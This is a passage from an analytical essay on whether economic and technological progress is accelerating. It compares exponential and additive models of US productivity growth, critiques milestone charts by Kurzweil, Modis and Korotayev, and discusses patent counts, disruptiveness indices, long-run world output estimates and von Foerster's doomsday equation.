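The United States overtook Britain as the most productive large economy in the early twentieth century, so its record is the better guide to the frontier from then on. American income per person has grown at a nearly constant percentage rate for most of that time, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that progress keeps accelerating. In *Long-Term Growth and Productivity Trends*, Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2018) estimate that GDP grew by 3.6% a year in 1890–1913. Population growth accounted for half of that, so output per person grew by 1.8% a year. On Gordon's figures, the rate was just over 2% in both halves of the twentieth century, a period that included electrification, the car, the computer and the early internet.

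If growth had been superexponential, following the hyperbola in the first section, its rate would have doubled each time income per person quadrupled. Income per person rose about ninefold between 1890 and 2000, so the growth rate would have tripled, from 1.8% in 1890 to 5.4% by 2000.

Growth has since weakened. *GDP per capita and TFP in advanced countries* (Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, 2017) found that GDP grew very slowly in the United States, the euro area, Britain and Japan in 2005–15, mainly because TFP was growing slowly.

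TFP is only one of the sources of growth in income per person:

growth in output per person ≈ TFP growth + effect of more capital per hour + growth in the share of people working + growth in hours per worker

In 1890–1913 the American figures were 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 and −0.1 percentage points, a total of 1.8. The total can stay steady while its parts change a lot, and TFP has changed the most.

### A large wave and a small one

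Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat built total factor productivity (TFP) series that start in 1890. They give capital a weight of 0.3 and hours of work a weight of 0.7 throughout. They count every hour equally, regardless of the worker's education, so the gains from a better-educated workforce show up as TFP.

Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2014), in *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries*, found that American TFP grew by about 1% a year before the First World War and about 5% a year after 1933. The second figure overstates technological progress because part of the surge was recovery from the Great Depression, which reached its bottom in 1933 after productivity had fallen for five years. But the 1930s also brought a cluster of new products, more private research and better roads, and productivity kept growing well past its earlier peak.

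The slowdown that followed is harder to date. Bergeaud and colleagues fitted straight lines to the logarithm of productivity and tested where a change of slope improved the fit. For the United States, they found a downward break in the late 1960s, several years before the 1973 oil shock that is often blamed for the slowdown. Most of the other countries slowed in the 1970s. Bergeaud and colleagues later broke down American growth and found that productivity's contribution declined from as early as 1950, apart from a revival in 1995–2005 as computers and communications equipment spread. That revival ended before the financial crisis, and mismeasurement does not explain why.

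Income per person held up better than productivity partly because more people took jobs. Bergeaud and colleagues cite an estimate that rising employment, together with a smaller decline in working hours, accounts for two-thirds of the American productivity slowdown of the late 1960s. Extra work raises output per person, but each extra hour tends to add less than the one before, which lowers measured productivity.

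The official figures in the first section show a partial recovery, with American TFP growing 0.4 points a year faster in 2019–25 than in 2007–19. Since 1947, TFP growth in a single year has typically differed from its average by about 1.2 points, as Philippon calculates in *Additive Growth* (2023). With that much variation, averages over twelve years and six years would typically differ by about 0.6 points even if the underlying rate never changed, so a rise of 0.4 points is no sign of a new wave.

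Productivity in Europe and Japan grew fastest after the Second World War, later than in the United States, as they adopted methods already common there. Average productivity growth across countries could therefore rise after 1945 while growth at the technological frontier was slowing.

Nobody has fully explained the waves. Bergeaud and colleagues estimate that an extra year of schooling raises TFP by 4.9%. Average schooling has risen by 9 to 11 years since 1890 in the four economies they studied, which would raise TFP by 44–54%, but American TFP has risen roughly eightfold. Even after they also accounted for the age of equipment and the spread of electricity and computers, at least half of the waves remained unexplained.

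### Gordon's great wave and the slow electric motor

Gordon calls the American surge "one big wave" and attributes it to four clusters of late-nineteenth-century inventions: electric light and motors; the internal combustion engine; petrochemicals and pharmaceuticals; and communication and entertainment, from the telephone to the cinema. He thinks computing has changed production and daily life less than these inventions did. He attributes the end of the 1995–2005 revival to a slowing of Moore's law and expects low growth to last.

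*Total Factor Productivity in Advanced Countries* (Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, 2017) supports him, estimating that computing and communications have so far raised productivity much less than electricity did, even after allowing for education and newer equipment.

The main reply to Gordon is that new technologies raise productivity only after a long delay. The economic historian Paul David argued this in 1990 using the history of the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current. Engineers had a practical design by 1867, but American factories began to convert to electric power in large numbers only after 1914–17, and the full benefits came in the 1920s and 1930s.

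David found several causes for the delay. Factory owners had working steam engines and waterwheels, and replacing them did not pay until they wore out. Many owners first added electric motors to the existing layout, which gained them little. The large gains came from redesigning the whole factory, including the building, around machines that each had its own power source. That required experienced architects and electrical engineers, who could gain this experience only by building such factories. Electricity also became much cheaper from about 1914, when regulators lowered regional prices.

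Several economists expect computing to follow the same course. In 1987 Robert Solow joked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and within a decade productivity growth had picked up. They see the years since 2005 as a pause while firms reorganize.

The argument depends on which starting date is used. The sharp break in computing performance came in about 1944. Adding David's lag of 50 to 60 years gives 1994–2004, almost exactly the dates of the revival, which would mean that the productivity gains from computing arrived on time and were small. Counting from the personal computer or the internet instead puts the main gains in the 2030s or later. The possibility of a long delay is a good reason not to dismiss a young technology, but without an agreed starting date, there is no way to tell whether its large gains are still to come or its effect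 is simply small.

Data on individual firms give another reason to doubt Gordon's view. An OECD study found that the world's most productive firms did not slow down after 2000, and suggested that their methods were spreading to other firms more slowly. French data also show no slowdown among the leading firms, but less productive firms caught up at the same pace as before. Bergeaud and colleagues suspect that very low interest rates kept unproductive firms in business. If they are right, part of the slowdown came from how economies used technology rather than from a shortage of inventions.

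### Growth by equal steps

Both sides of this dispute treat constant percentage growth as normal and a falling rate as something to explain. Jones and colleagues reject that starting point. They compare two simple models:

exponential: next year's TFP = this year's TFP × (1 + g) + random error

additive: next year's TFP = this year's TFP + b + random error

Here g is a growth rate and b is the amount added each year, and both can drift over time. In the exponential model, the error is proportional to TFP. If American TFP in 1947 is set at 1, an increase of about 0.025 a year fits its path since the Second World War well. The table shows how such an increase affects the growth rate.

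| Year | TFP | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.00 | 2.5% |
| 1967 | 1.50 | 1.7% |
| 1987 | 2.00 | 1.25% |
| 2007 | 2.50 | 1.0% |
| 2025 | 2.95 | 0.85% |

TFP doubles in forty years, and because it grows by the same amount each year, its percentage growth rate halves over that time. This would explain the American slowdown without any special cause. The rate for 2025 is also close to the official 0.8%, although the official figure covers only private business and does not count education as TFP.

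When TFP rises by equal amounts, output per hour still rises by growing amounts, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to install more machines. In the long run, output per hour grows about 1.4 times as fast as TFP (1 divided by the 0.7 weight on labour), so it rises about 2.7-fold when TFP doubles. But the percentage growth of output per hour falls, from 3.6% in 1947 to 1.8% in 1987 and 1.2% in 2025.

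The two models also imply very different long-run gains from inventing something earlier. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, imagines that the productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years sooner. If growth compounds, American TFP would now be 58% higher and GDP about twice as high. If growth is additive, TFP would be 10% higher and GDP about 15% higher. He finds the compounding result implausible.

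Philippon's explanation is that most ideas add to knowledge without multiplying it. A microscope can lead to new medicines, but growth compounds only if those medicines help people build better microscopes. He thinks computer chips come closer to this kind of feedback than most products, and can hardly imagine it in services "short of a true AI revolution".

### Which model forecasts better

Almost any smooth curve can fit the past, so Jones and colleagues compared the models' forecasts, using American data for 1890–2022 excluding 1942–46. For each starting year, they estimated the current trend from earlier data only, forecast TFP ten years ahead with both models, and scored each model by the probability it had given to the actual result. They started with a 90% probability that the exponential model was better.

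The scores were inconclusive until about 1960. Growth before the First World War was so slow that the two curves barely diverged, and neither model predicted the surge of the 1930s. Solow concluded in 1957, from data for 1909–49, that productivity grew at a roughly constant percentage rate, but the new test is inconclusive on those years alone. By the 1980s the test strongly favoured the additive model. With TFP in 1890 set at 1, the typical ten-year error was 0.26 for the additive model and 0.40 for the exponential one.

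The additive model's advantage does not come only from how it treats random swings, because the errors just given depend only on the central forecasts. The pattern of swings also suits the additive model, since TFP's percentage growth has become steadier since the 1940s, while the swings in its absolute yearly changes have stayed about the same size.

Chance might also explain why the additive model forecasts better. In 2023 Philippon simulated 5,000 histories of 73 years each in which growth was exponential, with the same average and variability as post-war American TFP. The additive model still forecast slightly better in about a quarter of them. Its margin was as wide as in the real data in only 2% of all the histories, and in 4% of those that happened to slow down in their second half.

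Professional forecasters seem to expect little compounding. Jones and colleagues converted ten-year productivity forecasts made between 1992 and 2022 in the Survey of Professional Forecasters into TFP forecasts, which stayed close to those of the additive model. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a forecaster who believes in exponential growth but lowers the rate after every disappointing decade will produce much the same numbers.

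The additive model also does better in most of the 23 countries with long records. Jones and colleagues report that the exponential model's ten-year errors are 30–60% larger. That range matches Philippon's 2022 results, in which the exponential and additive models had average errors of 0.171 and 0.130 for 1890–2019, and 0.162 and 0.102 for 1950–2019. In the newer estimates, for 1950–2022, the exponential model's errors are about 80% larger in the median country. The exception is Ireland according to the text, but Greece in the list of errors.

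Most of these countries provide weaker evidence of linear growth at the frontier than the United States does. A country that is catching up slows down as it runs out of foreign methods to copy, so its TFP could rise linearly even if TFP at the frontier grew exponentially. Taiwan, for example, was catching up while its TFP rose fivefold in nearly equal steps between 1955 and 2017. The additive model is still useful for comparing countries. As a fraction of American TFP in 1947, the yearly increase in TFP fell after 1990 from 0.037 to 0.016 in the euro area and from 0.029 to 0.012 in Japan, while it rose slightly in the United States. Growth in the euro area and Japan therefore slowed in both absolute and percentage terms.

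The choice of years can overturn results of this kind. Lange, Pütz and Kopp (2016), in *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?*, tested GDP per person in 18 rich countries. For 1960–2013, a straight line was the best model in 11 of them, including the United States. When they left out the years after 2007, it was best in only four. This shows how much a single recession can matter, but it does not refute additive TFP, which implies that income grows by larger amounts over time.

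### What "additive" depends on

TFP is a residual, so its path over time depends on what economists subtract. In 2022 Philippon tried several definitions of TFP on a second American series. When he counted better education as part of labour's contribution instead of TFP, the amount TFP rose each year fell by about two-fifths between 1947 and 2019, although the decline was not statistically significant.

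Economists can also define technology as multiplying labour alone, which amounts to raising TFP to a power of about 1.4. If TFP grows in a straight line, this labour-only measure curves upward. Philippon found nearly linear growth both in ordinary TFP with education included and in the labour-only measure with education taken out, and no clear statistical reason to prefer either. Whether growth looks linear therefore depends partly on the measure used. The decline in the percentage growth rate is a more robust finding, because it appears under every definition he tried.

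Many other models lie between these two. In the first section's equation, B is −1 for additive growth and 0 for exponential growth. Suppose TFP rose from 1 in 1947 to 2.8 in 2019. In 1983, halfway through, it would have been 1.90 with additive growth, 1.67 with exponential growth and 1.79 with B at −0.5, where growth still compounds, but weakly. Jones and colleagues accept that they cannot reject such models, and a later version of their paper calls American growth "conditionally additive". The evidence counts against a constant percentage rate since the war, and even more against a rising one, but it does not show that past progress contributes nothing to later progress.

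### Larger steps in each era

A single straight line cannot describe the longer record, because the post-war line, extended backwards, would reach zero in 1907. Philippon therefore allows the size of the step to change, and finds that it rose in about 1650, 1830 and 1930. The table uses his 2023 estimates, with the 1930 level set at 1.

| Era | Yearly step | Growth rate at start | Growth rate at end | Average growth rate |
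|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.00105 | 0.35% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.0046 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 1930–2020 | 0.0418 | 4.2% | 0.9% | 1.7% |

Productivity growth slows within each era and jumps at the start of the next. The average rate more than doubles from one era to the next, so the whole record is superexponential, yet the rate in 2020 was no higher than in 1830. Growth therefore accelerates when measured across eras, even though it has slowed over the long period since 1930.

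The jump in 1930 is partly an artefact of Philippon's switch from British to American data in that year, when the step becomes nine times as large. In American data alone, the break comes in about 1933, and the step grows a little more than threefold, from 0.017 to 0.057 of the 1890 level. That is still a large change, and it fits the spread of electric power.

The evidence for the earlier breaks is weaker. British TFP before 1890 is estimated from GDP per person on the assumption that hours of work were constant, although people probably worked longer hours as cottage industry spread after 1650. The two models also forecast British growth about equally well between 1600 and 1914, so growth by constant increments in those centuries is more an assumption than a finding. Philippon also located the breaks using the whole record, and a series of straight lines can fit almost any rising curve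 if the analyst can choose where the slope changes. For the American data since 1890, Jones and colleagues addressed this objection by allowing both models two breaks, and the additive model still forecast better.

To connect the eras, Philippon proposes that each year there is a 0.5–1% chance that a new general-purpose technology changes the step. The size of the new step depends on the level of TFP at that time, so progress still compounds in this model, but only when these rare changes occur.

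Three breaks are too few to show whether such events are becoming more frequent. The second came 180 years after the first, and the third 100 years after the second. If the interval had shrunk in the same proportion again, another break would have come in about 1986, but the revival of the following decade did not last. In Philippon's model, the chance of a break in the next ten years is 5–10%, however long ago the last one happened. A new break would also be hard to recognize. He estimates that a forecaster in 1830 would have needed until about 1850 to notice that the trend had changed.

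## Counts of patents, inventions and milestones

Other researchers have studied longer lists of events, from the taming of fire to the internet, or millions of patents and scientific papers, to find out whether large changes are coming closer together. Counting events doesn't require a unit of performance, but researchers must first decide what counts as an event.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

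The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known claim of this kind in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argues that each stage of technology supplies better tools for creating the next, so the pace of change keeps rising. In his view, a method improves until it exhausts its potential, and then a "paradigm shift" to a new method lets progress continue. He estimated that the rate of these shifts was doubling every decade, and that the twenty-first century would therefore bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace. A pace that doubled every ten years would give about 14,800 years' worth, but Kurzweil also holds that the doublings are speeding up, which would raise the total.

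His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, includes a chart of major events as evidence. The "singularity" is a time, which he puts at 2045, when change becomes too fast for unaided people to follow. Each point on the chart is an event, with the number of years since it happened on the horizontal axis and the number of years until the next event on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps shrinking from billions of years after the first life to a few decades in the twentieth century.

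The line stopped about thirty years before the book appeared. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended it to the month he was writing and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kevin Kelly added, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, that anyone drawing the same chart in 1800 would have found the singularity happening that year.

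Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, calls the extension invalid because an axis that measures years before the present can't continue into the future. He meant the chart only to show that change has accelerated in the past, and he uses charts with calendar years for forecasts. That answers Drum, but the chart is weak evidence even of past acceleration.

### How a steady history can look like acceleration

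Suppose one important event happened every century for 6,400 years. A historian who knows recent centuries better than distant ones lists only seven of the 64 events, the ones from 6,400, 3,200, 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago.

| Years before present | Years to next event, complete record | Years to next event, historian's list |
|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 100 | 3,200 |
| 3,200 | 100 | 1,600 |
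| 1,600 | 100 | 800 |
| 800 | 100 | 400 |
| 400 | 100 | 200 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 |

The complete record gives a flat line on Kurzweil's axes, while the historian's list gives a straight sloping line because the age of the event and the wait for the next one both halve at every step. The historian's omissions create all of the apparent acceleration. A historian writing 3,000 years earlier with the same habits would have drawn the same line, ending in his own time.

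Less regular dates also give a nearly straight line. For invented events 1,000,000, 300,000, 200,000, 50,000, 20,000, 9,000, 2,000, 700, 300, 60 and 20 years ago, a straight line through the logarithms has an R² of 0.99, where R² is the share of the variation that the line reproduces and 1 is a perfect fit. The next event can't be further away than the present, so no point can lie above the diagonal. And when about a dozen events cover ages from a million years down to twenty, the early ones must be far apart and the late ones close together. Real acceleration would produce the same pattern, so a straight line doesn't show whether the acceleration is real.

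### Where the milestones came from

Kurzweil took much of his data from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis used thirteen lists of turning points since the Big Bang. He pooled the events, looked for clusters of dates and treated each cluster as one milestone. He later counted 302 events, grouped into 28 milestones.

Against the charge of picking convenient events, Kurzweil mainly argues that many independent lists agree. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, objects that Kurzweil reached his total of 15 independent sources partly by counting an average of 13 of the lists as another list. The original lists weren't all independent either. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, admits that one list consisted of his own guesses and that another, from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, came without dates,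 so Modis supplied them. A third was a biology professor's class assignment. Only one list, Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", covered the whole period with its own dates.

Modis also had to turn dates into a measure of change. He assumed that a milestone's importance equals the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and that all milestones are equally important. It follows that

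change = constant / years to next milestone

A milestone followed by another after 50 years therefore counts as ten times as much change as one followed by another after 500 years, although nobody has measured the change itself. If historians pay closer attention to recent centuries than to ancient ones, and so list more milestones in them, the formula counts the difference as faster change.

Modis saw this risk in 2012, when he asked whether there might be no acceleration at all, only a tendency to remember recent events. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on the list beside the internet, and he doubted that people a thousand years from now would know what either was. Yet *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) has a new list of 14 milestones in human history, the last of which combines AI, big data and social media. The new list also changes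 the dates and order of older milestones. The earlier list put the emergence of *Homo sapiens* 555,000 years ago and the taming of fire 325,000 years ago, while the new one puts fire first, at 700,000 years, and *Homo sapiens* at 300,000.

Only five of the 14 milestones date from the age of steam or later. By Modis's dates, they are the Industrial Revolution (1800), modern physics and the technologies of its time (1903), nuclear energy with DNA and the transistor (1949), the internet with genome sequencing (1995), and AI (2023). The gaps are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, but this apparent acceleration depends on how inventions are grouped. The 1903 entry combines electricity, the telephone, radio, the car and the aeroplane. If the telephone had its own entry at 1876, the gaps would be 76, 27, 46, 46 and 28 years, with the shortest ending in 1903.

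### Forecasts from the milestones

Unlike Kurzweil, Modis expects milestones to become less frequent, because he believes that all natural growth eventually follows an S-curve. In his 2012 study, an exponential curve put the next three milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with infinite change by about 2022, while an S-curve put them in 2033, 2078 and 2146. The S-curve fitted past data only slightly better, which he called a weak argument for it.

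The exponential forecast has failed, since no milestone appeared on the dates it predicted, as Modis notes in his later update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. The S-curve forecast has not done well either if AI counts as a milestone in 2023, because that is ten years earlier than it predicted. Modis now expects a cluster of advances around 2050 in fields such as bioengineering and quantum computing, each adding less change than AI. These forecasts are hard to test because Modis decides what counts as a milestone.

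In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025), the Russian social scientist Korotayev corrects Kurzweil's mathematics. He divides one by each gap between successive milestones to get the number of milestones per year. An exponential curve fits these rates badly, with an R² of 0.28, while a hyperbola fits almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999. On the fitted hyperbola, the rate is about 2.05 divided by the number of years left until 2029.

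Korotayev found that nearly the same equation fits a list by the physicist Alexander Panov, with a constant of 1.89 and a date of 2027. Panov worked in Moscow, mostly from Russian sources, and Modis worked in Geneva from Western ones. They had no source in common, and only one event had roughly the same name and date on both lists. Korotayev had serious doubts about such lists until the agreement between the two equations persuaded him that the pattern is real.

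The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In the invented history above, the historian's list gives a rate of exactly 2 divided by the years before the present. A constant near 2 means only that each event is roughly twice as old as the next. If two people independently chose about one event for each doubling of distance into the past, both would find this equation, with a date of infinity close to their own time, even if their lists shared no events.

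Korotayev reads the 2029 date as a sign that a long acceleration is ending, not as a forecast of infinite change, and he thinks technological change has already begun to slow. He reasons from world population, which followed a similar curve for centuries but began to fall below it in the early 1970s, several decades before that curve would have reached infinity. The population slowdown is well measured, but the evidence for a slowdown in milestones would be the last two or three entries in a list.

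The calculated date depends on the method and the data. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams calculated 1921 by one method and 2025 by another. Panov got 2004 from his list, while Korotayev got 2027 from the same list. In *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) refitted Panov's list and got 2016, give or take three years. They also refitted Modis's list and got 2058, give or take 18 years, but they treated his dates as years before 2020, although he counted from 2000. Correcting this moves 2058 to about 2038.

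Bellina and colleagues also argue that the infinity comes from using a smooth curve to represent separate events. When they calculate one milestone at a time, each arrives after a finite wait and the sequence continues past the supposed date of infinity.

### Huebner's decline in inventions per person

The American physicist Jonathan Huebner reached the opposite conclusion from a much longer list. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), he took about 7,200 events from *The History of Science and Technology*, a chronology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans, and divided the number in each period by world population. Innovations per person peaked in 1873. By 2005 there were about seven a year for every billion people, roughly the same rate as in the year 1600. He also found that American patents per person had peaked around 1915.

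Huebner divided the number of innovations by world population, which grew from about 1.4 billion in 1873 to 6.5 billion in 2005. The number of innovations a year could therefore have quadrupled while the number per person fell. His result suggests that people have become less inventive on average, or that many of them lack the means to invent, but it does not establish that technology is advancing more slowly.

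The chronology has a selection bias that would make recent years look less inventive, because Bunch and Hellemans had limited space and the importance of a discovery often takes decades to become clear. Modis's milestones probably make recent years look more inventive. The futurist John Smart objected that much modern innovation happens inside machines and software, where the compiler of a chronology is unlikely to notice it.

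Huebner's patent figures have not held up as a forecast. In 2019 Americans received about 50 patents per 100,000 people, compared with about 40 around 1915. But that recovery is no better a measure of inventiveness than the decline was.

### What patent law does to the count

Patent offices record inventions as they happen, so patent counts don't depend on which inventions historians remember, but they do depend on the law. In 1852 Parliament cut the initial cost of a British patent from more than £300 to £25, and the yearly number soon rose about fourfold. In the United States, court decisions since 1980 have widened protection for living organisms, software and business methods. Each change added patents for inventions that might have existed anyway. Patent counts also depend on custom. Cornish engineers took out very few patents during the decades when they led the world in steam engineering.

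Even taken at face value, the American patent count does not show steady acceleration. Bellina and colleagues find that the number of patents has grown exponentially since 1800, but faster before about 1860 than after. The number of technology codes that the patent office uses to classify patents grew linearly until 1980.

### Breakthrough patents

A simple count gives a new kind of bottle cap the same weight as the transistor. Researchers often weight patents by how many later patents cite them, but American patents did not list citations systematically until 1947. Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, used the words of the patents instead, which let them start in 1840. They reasoned that an important patent should differ from what came before and resemble what came after:

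importance = similarity to later patents / similarity to earlier patents

The researchers compared the words in each pair of patents, giving most weight to terms that had been rare until then. They scored each patent by dividing its average similarity to later patents by its average similarity to earlier ones. A patent with averages of 0.3 and 0.1 scores 3, and one that resembles both groups equally scores 1. The first patents to describe a telephone, for example, used terms that few earlier patents contained and many later ones repeated. After adjusting for differences between years, the researchers called the top tenth of patents breakthroughs.

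Breakthroughs came in waves, led by electricity and transport in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications after 1980. Productivity tended to grow faster in the five to ten years after the index was high, which suggests that the index reflects more than changes in patenting practice. The correlation does not prove that the patents caused the growth, since firms may do more research when they expect demand to rise.

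These waves are about half a century apart, and there is no sign that the intervals are shrinking. They fit the productivity record only loosely, because no wave after 1980 was as large as that of the 1930s and 1940s. The method avoids the recency bias of milestone lists because nobody chooses the patents by hand. But it removes each year's average score to correct for changes in language and in the quality of scanned text, so it can't detect whether patents in general have become more original. Recent patents also can't be assessed fairly until there are enough later ones for comparison.

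### Are papers and patents becoming less disruptive?

Another measure asks whether new work replaces the work it builds on. If later researchers cite a paper without citing its sources, the paper has presumably made those sources less necessary. Its disruptiveness score is

(later works citing only the paper − later works citing both it and its sources) / all later works citing either

Suppose six later works cite only the paper, two cite both the paper and its sources, and two cite only the sources. Subtracting the two that cite both from the six that cite only the paper, then dividing by all ten, gives a score of 0.4. Scores run from −1 for work that only consolidates earlier ideas to 1 for work that displaces them completely.

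In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk calculated disruptiveness scores for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The average score of papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field between 1945 and 2010. The average for patents fell by 79–92% between 1980 and 2010, depending on the field. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same while the total grew enormously. This suggests that major advances continued at a steady rate, neither accelerating as Kurzweil expected nor collapsing, while minor ones became more numerous.

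Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attribute the decline to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so a single later citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Records without references are more common among older works, though most of the original documents do list references. If the true average score were zero throughout, but 10% of cited papers lacked recorded references in 1945 and 1% did in 2010, the measured average would fall from 0.10 to 0.01, a 90% decline caused entirely by missing data.

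Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They found that scores still fall after excluding works without references, and that their critics' own regression shows a statistically significant decline. They also argue that the critics used a database with nearly three times as many works without references as the one in the original study. With millions of papers, even a tiny decline is statistically significant, but they maintain that the decline that remains is large enough to matter.

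A separate problem is that authors now cite more works, which makes them more likely to cite a paper together with its sources and so lowers the paper's score. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, argue that this alone can make average scores decline. Disruptiveness may well have fallen, but the headline figure of more than 90% is not a reliable estimate of how much.

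AI is now changing how many papers researchers write. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) compared scientists who appeared to use language models with others who did not. The users posted about a third more papers in one large repository and over 50% more in two others. If total output rose by a third while the number of important discoveries stayed the same, the share of papers reporting one would fall by a quarter. Science would then appear to be speeding up if measured by the number of papers, and becoming less original if measured by an average score.

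## World output over thousands of years

The pace of world growth has changed greatly only once in the last three centuries, during the Industrial Revolution, and one case is not enough to show how often such changes happen. Some authors therefore go back ten thousand years or more to see whether the human economy has tended to grow faster as it became larger. Roodman calls this an outside view, a term from the psychology of forecasting for judging a case by how similar cases turned out. Taking an inside view means reasoning from the details of the case itself. In Roodman's account, the inside view is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poor countries will run out of methods to copy. On the outside view this is less certain, because growth has sped up enormously before.

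The table uses Roodman's estimates of gross world product (GWP), in dollars of 1990, with growth rates worked out from them.

| Period | GWP at start ($ billion) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 1.6 | 0.005% |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 2.0 | 0.07% |
| 1–1000 | 78 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 120 | 0.17% |
| 1500–1700 | 274 | 0.19% |
| 1700–1820 | 397 | 0.52% |
| 1820–70 | 741 | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 1,128 | 2.1% |
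| 1913–50 | 2,767 | 1.8% |
| 1950–60 | 5,318 | 4.7% |
| 1960–70 | 8,407 | 5.0% |
| 1970–2019 | 13,751 | 3.5% |

The first doubling in this series took about 6,000 years, and the last, from 2000 to 2019, took 19. But growth was slower in the first millennium CE than in the five thousand years before it, and slower after 1970 than in the two decades before.

### Where the ancient figures come from

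Gross world product (GWP) is population multiplied by average income. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies 4 million people by $400 a year to get $1.6 billion. His population figures before 1500 come mostly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Historians have some censuses from ancient China and Rome, but elsewhere they estimate how many people each kind of farming could support on a given area of land. McEvedy and Jones wrote of their early numbers, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published totals for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because later authors copied or adjusted earlier figures.

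The income figures are even weaker. The economist Angus Maddison estimated world income per person for the years 1, 1000, 1500 and later dates. The $400 for 10,000 BCE is his figure for bare subsistence. For the dates in between, Roodman assumes that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income falling from $551 to $541 during the Black Death, although Europe's survivors probably became richer. Between 10,000 BCE and 1500, population in the series grows about 110-fold, while income per person grows by little more than half. Any acceleration in GWP before 1500 therefore comes almost entirely from faster growth in estimated population.

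In an older series, the economist Brad DeLong estimated ancient incomes from population growth, using the relationship between the two from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War. He also multiplied growth since 1800 by four to allow for new and better goods. Roodman rejects the first step because people were escaping from subsistence in the period DeLong used, which makes it a poor guide to millennia in which they were not. He rejects the second because goods were also improving before 1800.

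Researchers who compile historical data for climate models put the margin of error in population at 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Errors this large can change whether growth appears to have accelerated. On Roodman's figures, GWP growth doubled from 0.039% a year between 10,000 BCE and the year 1 to 0.083% a year between then and 1500. If the world had 75% more people in the year 1 than he assumes, the two rates become 0.045% and 0.046%, and the acceleration almost disappears.

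### The doomsday equation

The equation in the first section, in which the exponent B sets how strongly the level affects the growth rate, began as a description of population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, after discarding any that seemed to be copies. In most species, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then grow faster. The best fit was

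population = 179 billion / (years left until late 2026)^0.99

The formula's exponent, 1/B, is about 0.99, so B is about 1.01 and the growth rate roughly doubles when population doubles. Each doubling of population takes about half the time remaining before the date when the formula gives an infinite population. The formula's typical error over two thousand years was only 7%.

Its best estimate for the date of infinite population was 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The exact day, Friday 13 November 2026, was a joke about von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026). On that day, the world had a little over 8 billion people, and population was growing by just under 1% a year. For a year earlier, the formula gives 179 billion people and a growth rate of 99%. Shendruk's *Good news! The world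 won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026) calculates that population should by then have been doubling about every six months.

The next table compares the formula with the population figures in Roodman's series.

| Year | Population by formula | Estimated population | Growth by formula | Estimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1968 | 3.2 billion | 3.5 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
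| 1993 | 5.6 billion | 5.5 billion | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2019 | 25 billion | 7.6 billion | 13% | 1.1% |

The formula began to fail for the population total only around 1993, as the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs, but the growth rate had dropped below the formula's in about 1975. In the 1960s, population had grown faster than the formula predicted, and the slower growth that followed took almost two decades to offset the excess. A quantity can therefore stay close to an accelerating curve long after it has stopped accelerating.

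In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) argues that von Foerster never expected the doomsday to happen and thought that social, biological or ecological limits would hold population down. Von Foerster's 1960 paper proposes a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would halve the birth rate and reduce the average family to just over two children. By Roodman's figures, births per woman fell from 4.97 in 1950–55 to 2.47 in 2015–20, almost exactly the change the paper called for. Cohen attributes the decline to people choosing to have fewer children, a possibility he thinks von Foerster overlooked.

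### Kremer's link from population to technology

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer offered an economic explanation for the pattern. As long as most people live near subsistence, better technology leads to more people instead of higher incomes, so population is a rough measure of technology. If more people also produce more inventions, the population growth rate should rise with population.

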